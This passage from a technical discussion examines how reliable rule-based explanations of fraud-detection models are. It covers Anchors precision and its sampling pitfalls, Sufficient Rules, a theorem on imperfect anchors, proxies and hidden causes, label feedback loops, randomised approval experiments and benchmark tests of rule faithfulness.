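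Nearly all of this agreement comes from payments that both the model and the surrogate pass. Several measures remove or limit the influence of these payments. The F1 score, calculated with the model's flags in place of fraud labels, is 2 × 0.96 × 0.192 / (0.96 + 0.192) = 0.32. Balanced agreement averages the agreement rates on payments the model flags (19.2%) and on payments it passes (99.996%). Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance at these flagging rates, here 99.401%, from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement.

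| Measure | Rule as surrogate | Surrogate that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all payments | 99.592% | 99.5% |
| Share of the model's flags reproduced | 19.2% | 0% |
| Balanced agreement | 59.6% | 50% |
| F1 against the model's flags | 0.32 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0 |

All five rows concern agreement with the model. Against the fraud labels, the rule's F1 is 0.20.

The same problem can affect an average of rule precisions. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines the "global sufficiency" of an anchor method as the average precision of its rules over all cases. If a method gives every payment the empty rule, the rule's precision is 99.5% for payments that the model passes and 0.5% for payments that it flags. The average is 0.995² + 0.005², or about 99%, even though the method explains nothing. Averaging over flagged payments alone gives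 0.5%, which reveals the problem. The risk is practical, since Seldon, a company that publishes an open-source version of Anchors, tells users that empty rules can be typical of very imbalanced data.

### Which payments the percentage describes

A precision figure is an average over a collection of payments, and the choice of collection can change the figure a lot. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, includes this choice in its notation, Precision(f, x, c, D), where f is the model, x the case, c the conditions and D the sampling distribution. The later Anchors notation, prec(A), omits D, as does a screen that shows only "96%".

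The bank could use its own recent payments as D, or it could make altered copies of the payment. The simplest way to make copies is to draw each feature independently, but a copy might then show three payments in the past day that total 20 and average 90, which is impossible. Anchors avoids many of these contradictions by taking all the values outside the rule from one real payment, although those values can still contradict the rule's conditions.

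Suppose the rule fixes the hourly count at five or more, and nine in ten payments in the data have a one-day count below five. If the one-day count is not in the rule, about nine in ten copies will have more payments in the past hour than in the past day. Say the model flags 69% of these impossible copies and 96% of the others. The measured precision is

0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.72

In the earlier Anchors example, the rule with the hourly count and the new device had this precision, so the search added the spending condition. With these numbers, the shorter rule would already hold for 96% of the copies with possible histories, and the search would have added the spending condition because of payments that nobody can make. Impossible histories can also let a poor rule pass the test, because the model's training data contain none and its scores for them may be arbitrarily high.

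Software adds further choices. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* copies randomly drawn training records and overwrites the rule's features with values from records that meet its conditions. All the overwritten values in a copy come from the same record if enough records meet the whole rule; otherwise, some copies get values from several records. If the invented bank had 50,000 training payments, about 50 would meet all three conditions, fewer than the 100 copies the program requests per batch by default. Some copies could then combine one customer's hourly count with another customer's device age, so that even the features named in the rule contradict each other.

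Seldon's software does not guarantee the 95% precision threshold. According to its documentation, the bins sometimes make that precision unreachable, and the program then returns the rule with the highest coverage even though it falls short. For text models, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) found that the official Anchors program samples differently from the published method and looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the highest coverage. Reproducing a precision figure therefore requires the rule, the sampling method and the software version.

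Precision estimated on artificial copies can hold up on real records. Ribeiro and colleagues checked their anchors on held-out records from three datasets on income, reoffending and loans. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across three types of model, near or above the 95% target. Coverage was sometimes very low, such as 1.1% for a neural network on the reoffending data. The plain count behind the invented rule's 96% is the same kind of check as the one on held-out records.

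### Sufficient Rules and the data's own distribution

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, propose a method that does without artificial copies. It first looks for the smallest set of features S that nearly settles the output. For a yes-or-no output y, the criterion is

P(Y = y | X_S = x_S) ≥ π

This is the probability that the model gives the same output as for the payment, among cases that share the payment's values on the features in S, while all other features vary as they do in the data. Amoukou and Brunel suggest π = 0.9. Their method then widens the exact values into ranges and looks for the largest box in which the criterion holds at every point. They call this box a Sufficient Rule.

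The phrase "at every point" makes this stricter than an anchor, whose precision is an average over the box. Suppose the 1,000 payments that meet the invented rule divide by hourly count as follows, and spending and device age make no further difference:

| Payments in the past hour | Payments covered | Flagged by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 200 | 168 | 84% |
| 6 or more | 800 | 792 | 99% |
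| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The rule "five or more" passes an average test at 95%, but it fails as a Sufficient Rule at 90% because a payment with a count of exactly five has only an 84% chance of being flagged. The Sufficient Rule would start at six. For a customer or analyst whose case is at the edge of the rule, the chance of a flag at that exact count matters more than the average.

In practice the method checks estimated probabilities. Amoukou and Brunel get them from a random forest, an ensemble of trees grown on random samples of the data, and prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the data grow. The forest treats all payments in a leaf alike. With the leaf-size formula from their experiments, a forest trained on a million payments would need at least 205 in each leaf. The 200 payments with exactly five in the hour are too few to fill a leaf, so the forest might merge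 them with others and miss the weak edge. To save time, the method searches only the ten features that the forest uses most.

Amoukou and Brunel compared Sufficient Rules with anchors on data about reoffending, health and staff turnover. On held-out records, Sufficient Rules matched the original output 95% to 97% of the time and anchors 92% to 96%. Sufficient Rules also had higher coverage on all three datasets. On the reoffending data, for example, coverage was 30% against 23%. Some anchors had more than 20 conditions, while no Sufficient Rule had more than nine. None of the datasets concerns payments or has an outcome as rare as fraud.

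Using the data's own distribution also has a drawback, because it can hide which feature the model uses. If a short gap between payments almost always accompanies a high hourly count, a rule about the gap can meet the criterion even when the model uses only the count. The rule would correctly describe how the model treats the payments the bank receives, but shortening the gap without changing the count would not change the score. Altered copies are better at detecting this because they separate features that normally move together, but they may represent payments that never occur in practice.

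### Rules with no exceptions

A strictly sufficient condition has no exceptions at all. In the notation used for anchors, a rule A is strictly sufficient for the output f(x) if

A(z) = 1 implies f(z) = f(x), for every possible input z

If a rule has 95% precision, the model gives a different output in one of every twenty cases the rule covers. These exceptions may be scattered or may all belong to one recognisable group. For example, the 40 exceptions to the invented rule could be all the purchases it covers at shops the cardholder visits every week. The rule would then be wrong about every such purchase and still have 96% precision.

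Testing a sample of payments cannot prove strict sufficiency. If the bank tried 1,000 randomly chosen payments that met a rule and found no exception, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of such payments. A proof requires analysis of the model itself. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) does this for text classifiers. Its method finds a smallest set of words that keeps the output the same under every permitted change to the rest of the text. It can also start from an anchor and add the fewest words that remove all exceptions. The guarantee covers only the permitted changes, so someone still has to decide what counts as a possible input.

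If "every possible input" includes any combination of numbers, a strict rule may need an extra condition just to exclude payment histories that cannot exist. Even with sensible limits on the inputs, strict rules tend to get longer. Amoukou and Brunel note that a guarantee without exceptions often requires many features in the explanation, which makes it harder to understand.

### The 2025 theorem on imperfect anchors

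Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that for some classes of model, an anchor with exceptions does not rule out any way the model might treat other cases. The result depends on their definition of "informative".

Their reader starts with a set F of models that might be in use, such as all decision trees. Learning the model's output for a payment x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the models that give x₀ that output. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models for which the same rule with the same precision would also be correct. Nearly any explanation eliminates a few models, so Günther and colleagues ask for more. They draw a random sample S of n other payments and compare the patterns of outputs that the two sets of models can produce on it. An explanation is informative for that n if

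Pr(F_explain restricted to S is smaller than F_predict restricted to S) > 0

There must be some chance that the explanation eliminates at least one pattern. If both sets can produce the same patterns on practically every sample, of any size, the explanation is uninformative.

For features with a continuous distribution, the theorem has three parts:

- If the trees can have any depth, anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are uninformative.
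- If the depth has a fixed limit that the reader knows, anchors are informative at any precision.
- If precision is exactly 1, anchors are informative even for trees of any depth.

The proof of the first part is by construction. Suppose an auditor receives the invented rule with its 96% figure, draws 200 payments that meet the rule, and imagines that the model passes all 200. A tree can produce these outputs and still match the 96% figure. It passes everything in a tiny box around each of the 200 payments, with the boxes so small that together they contain far less than 4% of the rule's probability. It also passes one further region, which brings the exceptions to exactly 4%, and flags everything else the rule covers. A similar tree exists for any other pattern of outputs on the 200 payments, so the 96% figure rules out none of them.

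Limiting the tree's depth prevents this because boxes use up leaves. A tree with at most K questions on each path has at most 2ᴷ leaves, and some samples are so varied that matching them takes every leaf, leaving none to arrange the exceptions. Perfect precision prevents it more directly, because the reader then knows the output throughout a region, and a random sample has some chance of landing there.

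In the construction, the tree is chosen after the auditor has drawn the sample, whereas a bank's model exists beforehand. For a fixed model with a true precision of 96%, a random sample of 200 covered payments would usually contain between 187 and 197 flags, and the chance of none at all is 0.04²⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The definition covers only what a reader can eliminate with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future research. The theorem is therefore compatible with using the 96% to predict how many of next week's covered payments the model will flag, if they come from the same distribution. But it does weaken inferences from the percentage to one particular payment, because an exception can be arbitrarily close to any case.

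It also concerns precision as a probability over a continuous space. A count over a finite list rules out more, since a model that flagged 960 of the bank's 1,000 covered payments cannot have passed them all.

An explanation can be informative in the theorem's sense without being useful. An ensemble of 500 trees with up to six splits per path is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 500 × 6 = 3,000. Because that depth is bounded, the second part of the theorem applies and anchors count as informative. But the proof uses samples large enough to fill 2³⁰⁰⁰ leaves, which is far more payments than anyone will ever make. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and they do not measure how much information an explanation carries.

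Collecting more anchors does not help if they do not overlap, because the first part of the theorem extends to any finite number of them. Its conclusion can fail when anchors overlap. For example, a wide rule might cover 1,500 payments with 40 exceptions, and a narrower rule inside it might cover 1,000, also with 40 exceptions. All the exceptions must then lie in the narrower rule, so the wide rule has perfect precision on the other 500 payments.

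Günther and colleagues say their results do not make such explanations wrong or useless, and they still accept the explanations as aids for exploring data or finding bugs. They object to high-risk uses, where the reader draws conclusions about other cases. They suggest that developers also disclose how complex the model is or show that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case.

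For a validator who wants to know what the model usually does, an approximate rule is a better summary than a strict one, especially if the exceptions come with it. A rule with three conditions and 40 known exceptions is short enough to remember, and the bank can test it every month on new payments. A strict rule for the same payment might need a dozen conditions and cover hardly any others. Seldon's program already stores examples of copies that meet the rule but get a different output. Reading the 40 exceptions would show whether they are scattered or whether the rule has missed a condition, as with the weekly shoppers.

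### Several true rules for one payment

Even a rule with excellent figures may have rivals that are just as good. Many payment features overlap, because they summarise the same events in different ways. Suppose the previous payment on the card was four minutes earlier. Rule A is the invented rule, and rule B replaces "at least 5 payments in an hour" with "less than 10 minutes since the previous payment". The counts might be:

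| Payments that meet | Number | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 980 | 945 |
| Rule A only | 20 | 15 |
| Rule B only | 20 | 15 |

Each rule covers 1,000 payments, of which the model flags 960, so the two rules have the same coverage and precision. Both are also true of the payment. The model may use the hourly count, the gap, both, or a third feature that accompanies them. Anchors favors rules with high coverage, but that would not separate these two. Where coverage does lead it to select one rule over others, the others are still just as true.

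This can happen even when features do not overlap. A much simpler model might flag a payment when at least two of three conditions hold: a high hourly count, high spending and a new device. If a payment meets all three, each pair is a strictly sufficient explanation, with no exceptions and no unnecessary conditions. Two analysts could therefore read different but correct explanations of the same payment, such as "high count and new device" and "high spending and new device".

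The search itself adds more variety. When Amoukou and Brunel ran Anchors repeatedly on unchanged records from the reoffending data, it returned an average of about seven different rules per record. Their own method returned an average of 1.5, even when they added slight noise to the records. A stable method keeps returning the same rule, but other rules can still be true.

Amoukou and Brunel argue that showing one explanation leaves out too much and showing all of them overwhelms the reader. As a compromise, they report how often each feature appears across the full set. In the two-out-of-three model, each feature appears in two of the three explanations, so its value is 0.67. A value of 1 means that every explanation in the set requires the feature.

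Overlapping features distort these values. If rules A and B were the only explanations, spending and the new device would each get 1, while the hourly count and the gap between payments would each get 0.5. A reader might conclude that the burst of payments mattered half as much as the device, although both rules require a burst and differ only in how they measure it.

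## Why a predictive rule does not identify a cause

A bank that finds "new device" in a rule may want to know whether the model would have given a lower score if the device had been familiar. It can test this by running the model again with different inputs. The bank may also want to know whether fewer frauds would happen if nobody could pay from a new device. This is also a question about causes, but rerunning the model cannot answer it because the answer depends on what thieves and customers would do.

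Research on explaining models mostly addresses the models themselves. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes in its glossary of the field that "explanation" generally refers to "how a model works, not how the world works". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. That paper is about lists of influential features, but people can easily make the same mistake with a rule, and researchers have tested experimentally how readily they do.

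*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives an example of a feature that predicts a loan without causing it. A bank grants a loan when the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings above 1,000,000 also take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a model trained on past applications could learn to predict a loan for anyone with a box. "Has a safety deposit box" would then be an anchor with perfect precision, and adding a box to an application could change the model's prediction. But renting a box would not get anyone a loan, whereas having savings of 45,001 would, because five times that amount exceeds 225,000.

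### Aggregated features change together

Aggregated features make it hard to say what an altered payment should look like when the bank reruns the model. Suppose a card has made four payments of 50 in an hour when a fifth payment of 300 arrives. The hourly count goes from 4 to 5, the sum from 200 to 500 and the average from 50 to 100. Since the average is the sum divided by the count, changing one of them always changes at least one other.

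A quick test overwrites the count with 4 and leaves the rest alone. The altered record then has four payments that average 100 and add up to 500, which is impossible. In a real alternative, the customer would have made one fewer of the earlier payments of 50. The count would be 4 and the sum 450, but the average would rise to 112.50. Take a hypothetical model that flags payments scoring above 0.75, with the score

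s = 0.08 × count + 0.004 × average

| Version of the payment | Count | Sum | Average | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As made | 5 | 500 | 100 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Count overwritten with 4 | 4 | 500 | 100 | 0.72 | No |
| One earlier payment removed | 4 | 450 | 112.50 | 0.77 | Yes |

The overwritten record suggests that the payment would have passed with four payments in the hour, but the payment would not have passed if the customer had really made one fewer.

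A sound test changes the payment history and recalculates every feature from it, including the daily and weekly totals and the time since the previous payment. The bank needs the raw payments and the code that builds the features, and someone has to choose the alternative history. The choice matters because removing the first of the four earlier payments gives the same count as removing the last, but a different time between the payment under review and the one before it.

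*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that changing one variable in the real world can change other inputs too. Many methods that use a model to give advice assume that the inputs do not affect each other, an assumption that Beckers says "rarely holds". In the loan example, savings equal the initial deposit plus 30% of income, so an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the bank told this applicant that their income and deposit were sufficient, they might spend 20,000 of the savings and lose the loan. Beckers suggests that an explanation should also name the variables that people must leave alone for it to hold.

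Attribution methods have the same problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature with reference values, while others average over cases that share the values of the known features. The two approaches give the same result only when the features are independent, which is not true of a count, a sum and the average calculated from them.

### A hidden common cause

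Even a perfect test of the model answers only the first question. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, define the effect of a yes-or-no feature on a model's output as

f(1, x′) − f(0, x′)

where x′ stands for all the other features, which keep their values. This difference describes an association that the model has learned. In their example, raising ice cream sales in the data increases the predicted number of drownings, although ice cream drowns nobody.

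A hypothetical bank has 10,000 accounts, and criminals have taken over 100 of them. New devices appear on 90 of the taken-over accounts, and on 900 of the other 9,900 because the owners of those 900 bought new phones. Fraud occurs on 80% of the taken-over accounts, whether or not the device is new, and on none of the others.

| Accounts | Number | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken over, new device | 90 | 72 | 80% |
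| Taken over, no new device | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Not taken over, new device | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Not taken over, no new device | 9,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All with a new device | 990 | 72 | 7.3% |
| All without a new device | 9,010 | 8 | 0.09% |

The bank does not know which accounts the criminals control, so it has only the last two rows. Fraud is about 80 times as common on accounts with a new device. A model trained on this feature alone would learn the two rates, and switching the device from old to new would raise its score by 7.2 percentage points. That increase correctly describes the model, but if the bank took it as the effect of a new device on fraud, it would expect a ban on new devices to lower the fraud rate to 0.09% across all accounts, leaving about 9 frauds instead of 80. By assumption, the ban would prevent no fraud, and it would block 900 honest customers from using their new phones.

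Statisticians write "do" for a value that somebody sets, to distinguish it from a value that somebody merely observes:

P(fraud | new device) = 72 / 990 ≈ 7.3%

P(fraud | do(new device)) = 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.8%

The probability of fraud is the same under "do(new device)" and "do(no new device)", so the device has no effect. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, such interventional probabilities cannot be derived from observational ones without further assumptions, however accurate the predictions are.

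The last two rows of the table could equally come from a bank where criminals can operate only from their own devices. A ban there would stop 72 frauds. The model would be the same if it were trained on either bank's device and fraud records, and so would any rule extracted from it. Telling the two banks apart requires knowing how the criminals work.

Cheng and colleagues would call the new device a proxy, meaning an observed effect of a cause that is missing from the data. They prove that a feature's average effect on a model identifies direct causes if the data include every cause, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly. When some causes are hidden, proxies also affect the model, as do some features that are neither causes nor proxies. If a hidden cause leaves no trace in the features, these effects cannot be interpreted causally.

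Fraud data can also easily break the condition about consequences. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about the payments company Stripe, Manapat mentions a feature that counts how often a card was declined in the past day. Those declines may result from a theft that has already happened and from the fraud model's own earlier decisions. The cell site of 0 that misled Fawcett and Provost was a clearer case, because the refund process produced it after the fraud.

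### Labels that follow earlier decisions

In the device example, the bank knew which accounts had suffered fraud. But real banks don't know which of the payments they decline were fraudulent, because no cardholder complains about a payment that never went through. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training data from eBay with about 2.06 million approved payments, which have fraud labels, and 3.91 million blocked ones, which have none.

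A bank can treat declined payments as fraud or leave them out of its data, and both choices distort its rules. The three-condition rule from the earlier sections covers 1,000 payments. The model flags 960 of them, and 300 of the 1,000, or 30%, are fraudulent. If the bank declines all 960 and records them as fraud, the rule's apparent fraud rate is at least 96%. If it leaves them out, only the 40 approved payments remain, and their fraud rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

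Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) report in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* that flagged applications are commonly recorded as fraud. They simulated this practice on more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, retraining the model each month and labelling as fraud every application that earlier models had flagged. In each round they set the threshold so that the model would flag 5% of the applicants recorded as honest. Measured against the true labels, the share of honest older applicants it flagged rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the fourth, an increase that was not visible in the recorded labels.

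A bank's old operating rules can affect the labels used to train a new model. If the bank has declined every payment of a certain kind for years and recorded each one as fraud, the model will learn that such payments are fraudulent. A program that extracts rules from the model may then return the old rule, which looks like independent confirmation of that rule.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, includes a task to find couriers who stole orders at a simulated delivery firm. The instructions given to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recommended using past enforcement decisions as labels. It built models that ranked couriers very well against those labels, with an AUC of 0.932 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the enforcement history was reliable in only one direction, so the AUC partly measured agreement with the firm's earlier decisions.

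Labels are also unevenly distributed among the payments that go through. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains that investigators can check only a few payments a day and choose the riskiest. Confirmed frauds therefore accumulate among the payments that the model already rates as risky. An account without a fraud label may still be fraudulent. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), many of the accounts that the method flagged were not on the list of known fraudsters at the time but were banned in later fraud cases.

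### Features that stand in for nationality, poverty or disability

The hidden factor behind a feature can be a fact about the customer. One input Manapat mentions is whether the internet connection comes from the country that issued the card. A mismatch may mean a thief is using the card abroad. It also occurs when a migrant uses a bank card from their home country, so a rule with this condition could apply to customers of some nationalities more often, even if the model has no field for nationality.

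A new device could be a proxy for poverty if poorer customers more often share phones or buy used ones that soon need replacing. It could be a proxy for disability if a carer makes payments from their own phone. A bank could test these possibilities only with information about the groups concerned, which it may not hold. In the invented example, a group that changes phones twice as often would appear twice as often among the 900 honest customers with new devices, although criminals are no more likely to take over its accounts. Someone who read the new-device condition as a cause might conclude that the group was prone to fraud.

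Pombal and colleagues describe how this can happen with age. Thieves who open bank accounts in other people's names tend to impersonate older people, who have larger credit lines, and they give fake email addresses. A feature that measures how fake an address looks is then better at detecting fraud among applicants who report an older age. Error rates can therefore differ between older and younger applicants even if fraud is equally common in both groups.

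### What happens when criminals learn a rule

A rule based on a proxy works only while criminals keep leaving the trace it describes. If the criminals in the device example learned of the rule and stopped showing new devices, they would still commit 80 frauds. But the fraud rate on accounts with a new device would fall from 7.3% to zero, so the rule would cover only honest customers, and the rate on all other accounts would rise to 80/9,100, or 0.88%. A rule based on a condition necessary for fraud would remain useful for longer, because criminals could avoid the condition only by not committing the fraud.

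*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured the effect of disclosing a decision rule. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if an algorithm predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Telling participants the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model designed to account for manipulation. The researchers set that model's weights to take into account their estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change. The participants were ordinary phone users earning small rewards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how organised criminals would respond, but the experiment shows that a disclosed rule can keep most of its predictive performance.

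Adaptation can also expose a weakness in the rest of the model. Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that made fraud in one group easy to detect during training but carried no information in the test period. The models that had looked best lost accuracy, as expected. They had also relied so heavily on the two features that they had not learned useful patterns in the others.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) points out that a faithful rule reveals part of the boundary between what a model flags and what it passes. Banks therefore have a reason to limit who sees their rules, as far as the law allows.

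### Prediction is enough for some decisions

Much of a fraud team's work does not depend on knowing causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who care about rain. One is deciding whether to take an umbrella and needs only a forecast. The other is considering a rain dance and needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If π is the payoff, a the action and Y the outcome, the value of doing a little more of the action is

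dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The first term depends on what Y will be, which has to be predicted. The last factor is the effect of the action on Y, which is zero when the action is taking an umbrella.

Reviewing a payment does not change whether the cardholder made it, but a review is more useful when the payment is likely to be fraudulent. In the invented data, 30% of the payments that meet the three-condition rule are fraudulent, compared with 0.2% of all payments. That is a good reason to review them first, even if nobody knows why the pattern exists. A ban on new devices needs a different justification, because it is useful only if it prevents fraud, and the rule does not show that it would.

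This defence is weaker when the bank has to choose what to do about a payment. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that directing help or scrutiny to the riskiest cases is the most effective policy only if it works best on those cases. They cite a US programme that required job seekers to use employment services if a model predicted they would be unemployed for a long time. The predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

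A bank that texts cardholders to confirm payments could miss preventable fraud if it texts about the riskiest payments first. Suppose 30 of every 100 type A payments are fraudulent, but texting stops only 3 of these frauds because the thief usually controls the phone number. Of every 100 type B payments, 15 are fraudulent and texting stops 9. Ranking by risk would put type A first, although texting prevents three times as many frauds per 100 payments in type B.

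Kleinberg and colleagues' main example uses predicted mortality to decide which patients should not have a joint replaced. The operation would be worth more to the riskiest patients if they were also in the most pain, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to consider that possibility. Indicators such as doctor's visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted mortality, which supports using prediction there.

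### The price of causal evidence

Approving some payments at random that would otherwise be declined is the most direct way to learn about them. Manapat describes this approach at Stripe, starting with a simple version that approves 5%. In his example, 100,000 payments score above the cut-off, 5,000 of them go through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent, so about 80% of the payments the model would block are fraudulent.

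Approving a sample of flagged payments means knowingly accepting some fraud losses. If the invented bank would otherwise decline all 5,000 payments that its model flags, a 5% sample is 250 payments. If 30% of those are fraudulent, the bank lets through about 75 frauds and learns the fraud rate among all flagged payments to within about 6 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. Only about 48 of the 250 payments meet the three-condition rule, so the margin for the fraud rate among payments that meet the rule is about 13 points. Halving these margins would take four times as many approvals.

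Stripe reduces the cost by approving fewer payments with very high scores, which are the most likely to be fraudulent. Each approved payment then counts in proportion to how unlikely its approval was:

estimated frauds = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if approved payment i proves fraudulent and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability with which it was approved. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of approval counts as 10,000 payments. Manapat found that single payments like this made Stripe's estimates jump. Fraudsters retry cards after a decline, so the random choice should apply to the whole checkout session.

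Qu and colleagues avoid deliberate losses by using the newest model's risk score in place of the missing labels for blocked payments. This raised precision, weighted by payment value, by 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points over training on approved payments alone, at the three recall levels they report. But the true outcomes of the blocked payments remain unknown, so the method cannot show where the newest model is wrong about them.

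Random approval shows the effect of declining payments, including how many honest customers are turned away. It does not show whether new devices cause fraud, because the bank randomises its own decisions, not which devices customers use. To test a ban on new devices, the bank would have to impose it on a random half of its accounts. If the ban worked as well as the raw rates suggest, the half with the ban would have about 4 frauds and the other half 40. In the hidden-cause example, each half would have about 40. Chance would typically shift the difference between the halves by about 9, so the bank could tell the two cases apart.

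The experiment would lock about 450 honest customers out of their new phones. It also depends on the assumption that treating one account does not affect another, which Liu, Raji and colleagues list among the standard requirements for causal claims. If thieves blocked from the treated half of the accounts moved to the other half, the ban would appear to prevent frauds that it had only displaced.

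Experimental results also go out of date. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that a bank cannot establish its current error rate only from past audits of randomly sampled automated decisions. Everything the bank has observed so far could be the same whether all of today's automated decisions are right or all are wrong. The bank therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change. For example, if audits that are four weeks old on average put the rate at no more than 0.5%, and the bank assumes it rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a week, the bank can put the current rate at no more than 0.9%.

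Audits also take analysts' time. In Deng's simulation on the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset, with no allowance for change, the method automated 84.4% of decisions, but analysts still reviewed 24.1% of cases. Audits therefore appear to have added about 8.5 percentage points to the 15.6% that were not automated. With fewer audits, the bank had to wait longer before it could automate anything.

A bank can also try to estimate the effect of its decisions from existing records, which allows no extra fraud but requires stronger assumptions. Liu, Raji and colleagues include the assumptions that every kind of payment had some chance of being approved and some chance of being declined, and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. A bank that declines every payment meeting a rule violates the first assumption, because it has no approved payments of that kind to compare. The second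 fails if analysts released some payments because the cardholder sounded genuine on the phone and nobody recorded that impression.

To estimate the effect of new devices from its records, the bank would also need to know which accounts the criminals had taken over. It could then compare taken-over accounts with and without a new device, find that 80% of each group suffered fraud, and conclude that the device made no difference. Getting this information would mean investigating accounts that seem fine, because 20 of the 100 taken-over accounts suffered no fraud and their owners may never have noticed the takeover. Recording takeovers only after a fraud would be cheaper, but it wouldn't help, because every recorded takeover would then involve fraud and no other account would. The comparison would therefore show no effect of new devices even at a bank where banning them would reduce fraud.

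## Benchmark tests of rule accuracy and faithfulness

A benchmark can compare a rule with a model's outputs or with the record of which cases turned out to be fraudulent. Researchers have mostly tested Anchors against model outputs and operating rules against fraud records. The two groups of tests also use different data, and none of the Anchors tests below uses payment data.

### Searching for exceptions to anchors

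Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked anchors against every possible input instead of a sample. They trained boosted trees on five public datasets, with 50 trees per outcome and up to three questions on each path. They rewrote each model as a set of constraints, such as "if these conditions hold, this tree adds this amount to the score". A solver program then either found an input that met an anchor's conditions but got a different output, or proved that none existed.

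In a small example with zoo animals, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset also meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The repaired rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

| Dataset | Anchors with an exception | Average conditions per anchor | Average conditions per exact rule |
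|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Online loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

An anchor failed if it had even one exception. Ribeiro and colleagues promise only that, with high probability, the output stays the same for at least 95% of the altered copies that meet the rule. A rule that leaves nine features free, each with four possible values, covers 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. If all of them were equally likely, 13,107 could get a different output and the rule would still have 95% precision. The solver also tries combinations that no real person has, whereas Anchors counts only those that its sampling produces. An anchor that failed may therefore have one exception or thousands, and the 99.7% does not mean that nearly all the anchors were wrong about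 typical cases.

The loan model was easy to explain because one or two features usually determined its output. For the German credit model, a rule without exceptions needed nine of the 21 features, about four times as many as the anchors contained. Checking an anchor took 1.3 seconds or less on average, and repairing one took up to about 8 seconds. Those times could be acceptable to a bank for alerts waiting in a queue, but these ensembles were small, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

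Other tests measure average precision, which is closer to what Anchors is meant to guarantee. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors with its 95% setting on single decision trees. The rules were neither precise nor short, and they often included features that the tree had not checked for the case being explained. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) compared Anchors with two slower methods on 25 benchmarks, measuring error as the share of covered cases that get a different output. Anchors had the highest error on all 25. But even the best method had an error of 10% or more on 16 benchmarks, which suggests that short, precise rules are often hard to find.

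These results are worse than the 93% to 99.7% that Ribeiro and colleagues measured on held-out records. The models, data and sampling differ, so a bank cannot assume that either set of figures applies to its own model. In tests on 100 cases, *ReasonX* (2026) found that a higher precision requirement made anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

### Anchors that contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues thought that two anchors were unlikely to contradict each other by giving different outputs for the same input. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) repeated the original Anchors experiments with three datasets and four types of model, then used a solver to check every pair of anchors with different outputs. They found contradictions in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from 0.25%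 for a random forest on reoffending data to 9.38% for logistic regression on loans.

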